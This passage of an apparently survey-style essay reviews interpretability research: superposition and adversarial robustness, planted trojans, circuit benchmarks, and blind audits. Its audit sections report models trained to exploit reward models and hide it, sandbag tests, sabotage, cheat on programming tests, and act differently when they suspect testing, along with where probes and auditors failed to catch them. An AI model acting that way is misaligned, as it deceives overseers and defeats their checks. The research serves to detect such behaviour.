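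These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, not how easily they succeed. Attacks still worked in the ten-dimensional networks, where the class vectors barely interfered, so something else must have made those networks vulnerable, perhaps interference between features in earlier layers. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

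### Adversarial training can increase superposition

If adversarial training works by reducing superposition, it should do so in every network. Bereska and colleagues tested this with the SAE-based measure introduced earlier, a layer's effective number of features F divided by its number of neurons N. To calculate F, they find each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

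F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For a layer with two neurons and an SAE with four features, F is 4 and the measure is 2 if each feature accounts for a quarter of the activation. If one feature accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.56 and the measure is about 1.28, because rarely used features count for less.

The researchers trained plain networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 against attacks of increasing strength. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, and limited some tasks to two, three or five of the ten classes. F rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every digit task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes.

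Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with capacity to spare adds features as a defence, which they call the abundance regime, while a network in the scarcity regime has to give features up. They report exceptions to this pattern. Some plain networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, and moderate adversarial training sometimes increased F where stronger training reduced it.

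Their results for ResNet-18 seem to contradict those of Gorton and Lewis:

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Measure | SAE reconstruction error | F/N |
| After adversarial training | Lower error, read as less superposition | Early layers lose up to half their features; late layers gain up to four times as many |

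Both could be right, since a task with 1,000 classes is more likely to exhaust a network's capacity. The toy models, with five times as many features as dimensions, are also short of capacity. But the two measures may not measure the same thing. F depends on how evenly activation is spread over the SAE's features, not on the angles between them. F could also change because Bereska and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for every network, and that penalty has less effect if adversarial training makes activations larger. The obvious next step would be to apply both measures to the same networks.

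An increase in F counts against the claim that adversarial training always works by reducing superposition. It is still compatible with the idea that superposition can cause vulnerability, because a network could add features and become more robust by arranging them so that an attacker gains little from the overlap. Similarly, toy models that arranged features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than expected.

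### Which features does adversarial training remove?

Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. The experiments use the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When all features had the same strength, adversarially trained models dropped more of them than standard models did at four levels of sparsity. Elimadi chose those levels because the difference was consistent there, so the results don't show how general the difference is.

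In the main experiment, 30 features were "robust", with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were "non-robust", with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity. At the two highest levels, the standard models dropped none.

The low values probably explain this result. The attack's length is a tenth of the average length of an input, which depends almost entirely on the large features. At a sparsity of 0.90, about three large features are active, each with a value near 5.7, and the attack has a length of about 0.94. About seven small features are active, each near 0.19. The attack could erase all seven with a change of length 0.5, just over half its full length. The model also loses little by ignoring the small features, since they carry only 0.26% of the total squared signal (70 × 0.2² compared with 30 × 6²).

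Low values alone don't explain why adversarial training dropped these features, because standard training kept them at high sparsity. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that adversarial training drops features that are small compared with the attack. Vulnerability to small changes is part of what Ilyas and colleagues meant by "non-robust", but they were describing patterns that help predict a class, and this model has no classes. Elimadi acknowledges that the labels are an approximation. Random noise of the same length as the attack would be a useful control, because it might make the model drop the same 70 features.

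The paper's second explanation, that dropped features cause harmful interference, has weaker support. The paper defines the interference matrix as WWᵀ, where W is 20 × 100. That product is a 20 × 20 matrix comparing the model's dimensions, so it can't give a value for each of the 100 features. The correct matrix is WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. This may be only a notation error, since WᵀW would give the reported values near −1 for features stored as opposite pairs.

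Even with the formula corrected, the calculation has another problem. It first scales the feature vectors in W to length 1 to make them comparable, but a feature counts as dropped when its vector is shorter than 0.01. If a dropped feature's vector has length 0.005 and lies at 60° to a kept vector of length 1, their overlap is 0.0025 before scaling and 0.5 after. The reported interference of dropped features may therefore reflect the directions of leftover vectors that hardly affect the model.

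### Which links are causal?

The link from robust training to interpretable features has the strongest causal support. Researchers can train the same architecture on the same data with and without attacks, so the training method must cause the difference in the synthesised images. The reason for this effect is less certain. Bereska and colleagues point out that if the benefit came only from having fewer features, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in every case. Networks that gain features may instead be replacing shortcuts with patterns closer to those people use, or the benefit may be limited to networks short of capacity.

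Evidence for the reverse effect, that interpretable features make a network more robust, is best treated as correlational. Gradient penalties and cortex-like filters make networks more robust, but both change more than interpretability. A better test would make a network's features easier to understand while holding its sensitivity to small input changes fixed, then measure how well it withstands adversarial attacks.

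The links between interpretability tools and attacks come from using one field's methods in the other, so they don't establish that interpretability produces robustness or the reverse. But each successful attack is a causal test of a particular explanation. For example, pasting in the baseball changed the classifier's answer, which is better evidence for the association than the map alone.

Superposition could cause both adversarial vulnerability and unreadable neurons, but researchers have manipulated it and measured the resulting harm from attacks only in the toy experiments. Bereska and colleagues suggest using a larger network's architecture to limit superposition, then measuring whether robustness improves. Until someone does this, it will remain unclear how much of real classifiers' vulnerability comes from superposition.

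## Tests with planted answers and simple baselines

When researchers plant a flaw or an algorithm in a network, they can check whether an explanation of it is correct. Suppose an engineer adds a small white square to a few hundred photographs of cats, labels them "car", and includes them in the small classifier's training data. The classifier learns to label any photograph with the square "car", but its test score hardly changes because no test photograph contains the square. The engineer can then test an interpretability method by checking whether it leads someone to the square or only to ordinary car features such as wheels.

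A correct answer may still be weak evidence for the method, because the engineer might have found the square without it, by looking through the training photographs. A good test therefore also measures how well people do with the simplest alternative.

### Trojans in image classifiers

Security researchers call this kind of planted flaw a trojan, and the pattern that sets it off a trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in the image classifier ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on altered or relabelled pictures. There were four of each type:

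| Type | Example | How often the trojans worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into any picture makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrawing any picture in the style of jaguar fur makes the answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the scene makes the answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first tested 16 input attribution methods, which highlight the pixels that influenced an answer. Even on pictures that contained the trigger, most were barely better, if at all, than a simple edge detector at marking where the patch was.

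They then tested nine tools that don't need pictures containing the trigger. These tools synthesise or search for inputs that make the network give the wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best result was 49%. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 49% means that only about 42% recognised it (0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49). No tool reliably helped people find the style triggers.

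Casper and colleagues synthesised images for the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the score of the wrong answer. These images helped people less than images synthesised for the output neuron. The researchers suggest that several neurons together represent a trigger, and that many of the ten also respond to irrelevant things.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report other teams' results on the benchmark in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. An entry by Yun and colleagues beat the 49% record. Contestants also had to identify four secret natural triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

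| Entry | Method | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Search for natural images that fool the network when pasted into others | 1 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Synthesise varied images for the output neuron | 3 |
| Moore and colleagues | Estimate a trigger, describe it in words, then redraw it with an image generator | 3 |
| Nicolson | Make concept vectors from words | 4 |
| Yun and colleagues | Train an image generator to produce patches that fool the network | 4 |

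Nicolson's entry is the clearest success for an inner method. It trains a linear map from the vectors of CLIP, a model that represents words and pictures in a shared space, to the classifier's activation space. The map can turn any word into a concept vector without example photographs. The method measures how much each class score rises along that vector, then subtracts the same measurement taken on a network without trojans. For the class "drum", both networks might be sensitive to "drumstick", but only the one with the trojan would be sensitive to "carrot".

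Both entries that found all four triggers compared the network with a clean one, which an engineer looking for an accidental flaw rarely has. Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans create unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. The style triggers remained hard to find even with these advantages.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a competition in which teams received the planted outputs and had to recover the text that triggered them. Finding some text that produced the output was much easier than recovering the original trigger. A method's score can therefore depend on whether it must recover the planted trigger or only find text that works.

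### Networks with known circuits

In a trojan test, the experimenter knows what behaviour was planted but not which weights and neurons carry it out. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, solves this by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might report what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One part of the compiled network marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. After the tokens x, a, x, b, the output is 2/4 = 0.5. A method for finding circuits should identify both parts and nothing else.

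Compiled networks are unusually tidy. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions, so there is no superposition unless the researcher adds it, and most of the weights are zero. InterpBench, introduced by Rohan Gupta and colleagues in 2024, instead trains networks to contain a chosen circuit. Suppose the chosen algorithm adds two numbers, and one attention head is supposed to carry the first number:

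1. Run the network on 2 + 3 and on 7 + 1.
2. Copy the head's activation from the second run into the first.
3. Train the network to answer 10, because the algorithm would now add 7 and 3.
4. Copy the activation of a head outside the intended circuit in the same way, and train the network to keep answering 5.

The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network, but the circuit may not resemble one that ordinary training would produce. The last step trains every part outside the circuit to have no effect. Ordinary training doesn't require this, and GPT-2's circuit for names has backup heads that take over when others fail. InterpBench is therefore a useful test of a method, but it may leave out the hardest part of the problem.

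The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published by Aaron Mueller and colleagues in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models, with one InterpBench network among its five models. Its first track scores circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they preserve:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure such as the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, N is the whole network, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the network with every connection disrupted. If m(N) = 3.5, m(C) = 2.5 and m(∅) = −0.5, then f = 3/4 = 0.75. A second circuit that leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score might have m(C) = 4.5, which gives f = 1.25.

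MIB calculates f for circuits of many sizes and summarises the results in two ways. One summary gives higher scores for higher values of f, so the second circuit scores better. The other measures how close f is to 1, so both circuits score as equally far from the model. The distinction matters because a circuit that outperforms the model doesn't explain the model's mistakes.

The best methods on this track were refined versions of attribution patching and methods that learn a mask. In ordinary models the true circuit is unknown, so a high f shows only that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers remove the rest of the model in a particular way. Researchers can compare a circuit directly with the true one only in the InterpBench network.

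The second track tests how well methods locate where a model stores a given intermediate value, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search did best. It learns which directions in a layer to swap between runs so that the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. The gap between distributed alignment search and SAEs partly reflects the task, because distributed alignment search learns from examples of the value and SAEs don't.

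### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to discover it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams had the model's weights and training data, and they discovered the hidden objective using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not discover the objective.

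This result doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, though it is often cited in favour of interpretability. Searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to the model's internals, later proved a good baseline in the same game.

AI agents make such comparisons easier because a researcher can run the same agent many times without it remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an agent that solved the same game 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled many agents' findings. It reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the results may not carry over to other models.

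Every model in that game had a planted problem, so a suspicious auditor couldn't raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without one. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Auditors at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Relying at first on transcripts, prompts and linear probes for deception, they caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

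The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, where reading transcripts had failed. But the opposing team had given some innocent models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these also set off the probes. In a second phase, the auditors fine-tuned each model on correct answers. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, and the auditors still got only two of five right. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after they knew the answers, so the promising results are weak evidence that SAEs would have changed the outcome.

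Auditors can do much better if the model isn't trained to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two innocent models.

### Which tools help an auditor?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then underwent weaker or stronger training against confessing, which gave four models per behaviour. An agent investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if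 any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model writes prompts that make the model produce the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

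The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that do use them helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they did slightly worse than chatting alone. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

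SAEs helped with particular behaviours. On a model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for governance and regulation gave it topics to ask about. With automatically generated prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features for the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent failed to follow them up. The low scores therefore reflect both the tools and the agent's ability to use them.

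A more basic problem is that questioning a model may reveal the answer before any tool for examining its internals can contribute. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might approve a request if oversight is low and logging is off. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false one. A language model saw ten decisions from one of these models, sometimes with the output of one tool, and then predicted that model's other decisions.

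| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them was the best method. Otherwise, only relevance patching and a plain gradient method gave consistent gains. Both scored how much each input field mattered to the decision, so they count as input attribution even though they need access to the weights. The methods for explaining hidden representations or circuits gave no reliable gains.

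Zhong and colleagues traced this to what the tools measured. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% for the logit lens. Which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Those scores mostly reflected that the input mentioned logging, whether or not logging affected the decision.

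A simple baseline was competitive even with relevance patching. It was a program that was given the form of the rule, a decision tree, and took a vote among the trees consistent with the ten decisions. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without access to the model's internals. This comparison is a little unfair, because an auditor doesn't usually know what form a hidden rule takes.

Planted behaviours may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which could make their models easier to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit in these games carries over to behaviour nobody planted. Results vary even between planted behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions. All three inner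 methods helped an auditor find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Questioning worked best on models that tended to mention their bias (correlation 0.79).

Some internal states have no planted answer. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, uses written descriptions of activations to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so the researchers checked that the descriptions mentioned it more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. These results reasonably support the method, but they can't rule out that it detects some other difference between tests and real use.

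### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Researchers have also compared SAEs with simpler methods on human-labelled data, where the right answers are known. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE features and ordinary probes on the original activations, using 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on conditions where SAEs might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

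SAE probes did best on some of the 113 datasets, but with that many datasets this would happen even if the method had no real advantage. The researchers therefore tried several probes on each dataset and kept the one that did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the choices didn't consistently improve the final results. The researchers also used SAEs to find mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but got similar results with simple methods.

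In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on types of request absent from its training data. A probe using a single SAE feature did much worse, and probes that combined several features fitted the training data but generalised less well. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that mattered for this task. Training them further on conversations closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

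AxBench, also from 2025, compared ways of steering a model, for example making it mention a chosen concept while still answering the question. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and any zero rating makes the score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, compared with 0.17 for SAE features. Fine-tuning also did much better than SAEs. For detecting concepts, the difference between two averages (the simplest concept vector) had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for SAEs.

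Part of the steering gap came from choosing the wrong features. A feature that is active on text about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce such text. Dana Arad and colleagues showed later in 2025 that selecting features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to methods trained on labelled examples. Prompting remains a demanding baseline because it takes almost no effort, although it can't show which representations the model uses.

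Defenders of SAEs reply by citing Peng and colleagues' distinction between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides evidence for this reply by using SAE features to explore collections of text. This revealed unexpected correlations more reliably than having language models read the text. It also revealed a behaviour that a model had learned from specially formatted examples in its training data.

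*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared SAEs with a language-model summariser on records of models learning to play the strategy game Diplomacy. SAEs detected detailed patterns such as role-playing and language switching, while the summariser found bugs in the game environment and changes in strategy, so the two methods complemented each other in that setting.

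The audits are a harder test of this reply, because an auditor also starts without knowing what to look for. If SAEs were generally good at discovery, they should have helped more in AuditBench, where automatically generated prompts did much better. However, the AuditBench agent had features from only 50 general prompts, which might never have activated the hidden behaviour, whereas a collection of text contains thousands of examples in which a pattern can stand out. The case for using SAEs for discovery is therefore stronger for large collections of text than for finding hidden behaviour in a single model.

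## Whether the field has been productive

If a prompt or a simple probe often does as well as a more elaborate method, researchers have to justify the years they spent on the elaborate ones. Critics were asking for such a justification before most of the comparisons with baselines existed. In 2022, Räuker and colleagues concluded from their survey that the status quo in interpretability research was "largely unproductive".

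### The charge in 2022

This verdict is based on five complaints. Some are about whether the field's methods produce true claims, and others are about whether anyone can act on those claims.

| Complaint | Example | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers treat hypotheses as conclusions | Someone thinks a synthesised image looks like a dog and calls the neuron a dog detector | Method |
| They cherry-pick | A paper shows the circuits that turned out to be readable and omits the others | Method |
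| They work on toy tasks | A method explains a classifier of handwritten digits, and nobody tries it on a large model | Both |
| They lack accepted benchmarks | Every paper chooses its own test | Both |
| They produce few tools that help engineers | An explanation changes nothing that an engineer does | Usefulness |

Räuker and his co-authors rank three ways of checking an explanation. The weakest is to look at a method's output and say what it resembles. A better way is to test a simple prediction, such as that a supposed dog neuron is more active on dogs than on other animals. The best way is to show that the explanation helps someone do something useful, such as design an attack, make an edit with a predictable effect or find a planted flaw.

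Cherry-picking can make a poor method look good. If a method gives a correct explanation for only 5% of neurons, a researcher who tries it on 200 neurons will still have about ten successes to show. The survey adds that cherry-picking may also lead the field to favour methods that explain only simple parts of a network. It recommends testing methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary.

The complaint about toy tasks is partly that studying small networks is of limited use, because they can often be replaced with models that are easy to understand anyway. The survey's example is capsule networks, which represent each feature with a group of neurons. They did very well on handwritten digits, but in 2022 they were still not competitive on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs.

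Criticisms of the field's methods and of its usefulness need separate answers, because sound methods and useful results don't always go together. The ROME editing method worked well even though causal tracing turned out to be a poor guide to where edits succeed. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences with the right name is among the best-tested explanations in the field, but engineers had no need for it.

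Räuker and colleagues objected that few of the field's methods could compete in real applications, which is a narrower criticism than the word "unproductive" suggests. They also wrote that exploratory work is valuable and should continue, and that a number of techniques had proved useful for debugging.

### Earlier versions of the charge

Zachary Lipton complained in 2016 that people wanted interpretability for conflicting reasons and used the word for different things, such as understanding how a model works and explaining a decision afterwards. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim warned that without clear criteria, researchers might favour methods that appeal to intuition over ones that help in practice. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that many of the problems interpretability is supposed to solve can be solved in other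 ways. These three arguments are mainly about purpose, whereas Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, also writing in 2020, were more concerned with method. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they objected that attention heatmaps and pictures of what neurons respond to build intuition but often don't yield a claim that an experiment could refute.

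### Later critics

Stephen Casper, one of the survey's co-authors, expanded on the charge in a 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He wanted researchers to judge tools by whether they help engineers diagnose and fix networks, and he thought weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. Much of his criticism targeted mechanistic interpretability, and he challenged its practitioners to work out the secret rules he had used to label the training data of two small networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both parts later that year. This is a real success, since they didn't know the answers in advance, but it doesn't address the complaint about toy tasks.

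Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the goal itself is the problem. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that complex systems such as brains and the weather can't be reduced to a few small mechanisms that a person could follow, and that large neural networks are probably similar. On this view, researchers should expect slow progress and would do better to start from high-level patterns in a network's representations.

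### Does slow progress show that the approach is wrong?

Slow progress is some evidence against an approach, but how much depends on how likely slow progress would be if the approach were sound. Suppose someone thinks an approach has a 50% chance of being sound. They also think a sound approach would have a 50% chance of producing few practical tools in its first decade, while a mistaken one would have a 90% chance. Seeing few tools should then lower their confidence in the approach to 36%, which is a meaningful drop but far from a refutation.

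Even a sound approach might have produced few tools, for other reasons. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) partly blame incentives. Conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no equivalent pressure. Even useful methods spread slowly because they require specialised knowledge, and most need access to weights that leading companies keep private. Orgad and colleagues also point out that models have existed in their current form for only about five years.

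These explanations are plausible, but publication incentives don't explain cases where prompting beats SAE features at steering the same model on the same task. Such head-to-head comparisons are therefore stronger evidence than the slow progress, although they count against particular methods and not against inner interpretability as a whole.

### Does complexity rule out useful explanations?

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that nobody will read a full account of a large model. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits. A 300-page book holds about 600,000 characters, or roughly 5 million bits, so writing down the weights would take over 25,000 such books. Some of those bits may be redundant, but any explanation short enough to read will probably leave out most of what the network does.

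A short explanation can answer a particular question without tracing every step of a model's computation. For example, researchers proposed that a small Python model detects nested lists by averaging a signal over the text so far, and they used this one-sentence explanation to predict that the model would fail on long lists.

A partial explanation of a model is weak evidence that something is absent from it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Suppose the team initially put the chance of such a circuit at 10%, and thought it equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Even if the team's method never misses a circuit in the part it examines, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 7%. Complexity is therefore a serious problem for using interpretability to certify that a model is safe, but a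 much smaller one for using it to find and fix a particular fault.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection applies mainly to explaining a whole network as a collection of circuits. They recommend studying high-level patterns in representations, which researchers can do with probes and concept vectors. Both are classed as inner interpretability methods in the 2022 survey.

### The case for basic science

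David Bau, who led the work on Network Dissection, defended curiosity-driven research in December 2025. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights, so funding only those with an obvious application would be a mistake.

Induction heads are a good example of productive interpretability research. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace". Researchers described these heads in 2021 and 2022 to explain how language models learn from patterns in their prompts. Orgad and colleagues report that older state-space models, an alternative to transformers, lacked this mechanism, and that this finding directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer state-space model. Similarly,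 a 2021 account of neuron blocks as a kind of memory led to later work on editing facts in models.

The claim that the work will pay off later is compatible with any record, including complete failure, and almost any large field has a few successes in hindsight. A better test is how often the findings influence people outside the field. Marius Mosbach and colleagues found in 2024 that others do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas and seldom as the reason for a change in training, architecture or evaluation. This suggests that the work has had influence, though less of the kind called for in the 2022 survey.

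### Pragmatic interpretability

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded to the disappointing record by no longer aiming to understand a model fully. In their approach, which they call pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of future systems, find a proxy task they can study on current models, and use whatever method works. Barez and colleagues class the blind audit of a model with a hidden objective as an example of this approach, because finding a planted goal is a proxy for finding one that arises by accident.

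This answers the complaint about usefulness, since a method that doesn't help with the task has failed. But much of the complaint remains, because researchers may use methods that never look inside the network, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning. Success in this programme therefore doesn't necessarily show that inner interpretability is useful. The results also depend on how good the proxy is, and planted goals may differ from natural ones.

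### Ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, argued the opposite in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, he argues that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, because a dangerous mechanism may lie in the part nobody understands, so researchers should aim to reverse-engineer models completely. Since current methods fail the strictest tests, he proposes starting with looser measures, improving on them steadily and then moving to stricter ones. One such measure is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Another is whether a person or model can use a feature's description to predict its activity.

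The plan for measuring progress is the best part of this argument, because it would show whether the programme is advancing long before it finishes. The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size from sparse training is the kind of result the programme needs. But the goal is very distant, and people who think they have understood a network can keep finding things they missed. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining elements, like adding hours on a clock. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

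This history is encouraging about the method, because each team made claims specific enough for the next to correct. But the corrections took two years on tiny networks, which is less encouraging for work on larger ones. Barez and colleagues expect pragmatic work to have an impact sooner, but think ambitious work is harder for a deceptive model to evade. If they are right on both points, the choice between the two depends partly on how much time there is, which interpretability research can't determine.

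### Calls for claims that can fail

Several papers in 2026 accept much of the criticism and propose standards for meeting it. Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that makes an English-to-Spanish translation system produce the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". The first reading would mean that the system infers gender from a profession, while the second might be harmless. More data of the same kind can't show which reading is right, so the neuron has to be tested on a different kind of example, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

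They find that current causal methods often fall short in three ways. Changing a feature may alter several behaviours at once, affect similar inputs differently, or produce an effect that other features could explain equally well. None of the method families they compare meets all three of their standards.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, tested whether papers still present hypotheses as conclusions. They examined ten papers, and none had a section stating the assumptions needed for its evidence to establish its causal claims. Many papers instead reported a score, such as the effect of an ablation, as if that were enough to support the claim. A paper that ablates an attention head by setting its output to zero, for example, should say that it assumes the zero does no damage of its own. Lin and Liu chose the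 ten papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is across the field. Two people then coded 30 papers and found the same general pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They judge this by how precisely the work specifies the action and how well it tests the result. An editing method with code and measured side effects scores high on both criteria, while a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with each other.

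Stella Biderman and colleagues want researchers to shift their attention from finished models to training. They want to understand how models learn well enough to predict important properties before training ends, identify why a bad tendency arises, and intervene in time. This is a demanding standard of usefulness because a wrong prediction is easy to detect.

These standards would make failures more visible, but researchers can adopt them without meeting them. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

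### The record of use

The criticism is partly that the field has not been useful, and the most direct reply is to list cases where someone used an inner interpretability method for a purpose outside the field.

The clearest example comes from Google. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at the company added probes to production deployments of Gemini, its main family of language models. Probes suit misuse monitoring because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. A linear probe on a layer with 5,000 activations needs 5,000 multiplications per token, whereas a separate monitoring model with a billion parameters needs about a billion. The deployment shows that engineers found probes worth using, but it doesn't by itself show how much misuse they catch, or how much a text classifier using similar compute would catch.

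The second case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so good results on safety tests might not predict its behaviour in real use. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and suppressed it during tests. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, which describes its safety testing, that this sometimes made misbehaviour more common. The finding affected how far the test results could be trusted, but the company still released the model.

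A simpler method, reading the model's answers, could have revealed part of this, because the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Estimating how the model would behave without that suspicion is harder. Engineers can make tests more realistic, but they can't be sure that this removes the suspicion, and telling the model that a test is real may make it more suspicious. Access to activations seems to offer a real advantage for this task. The estimate still needs a control, such as a random vector of the same length.

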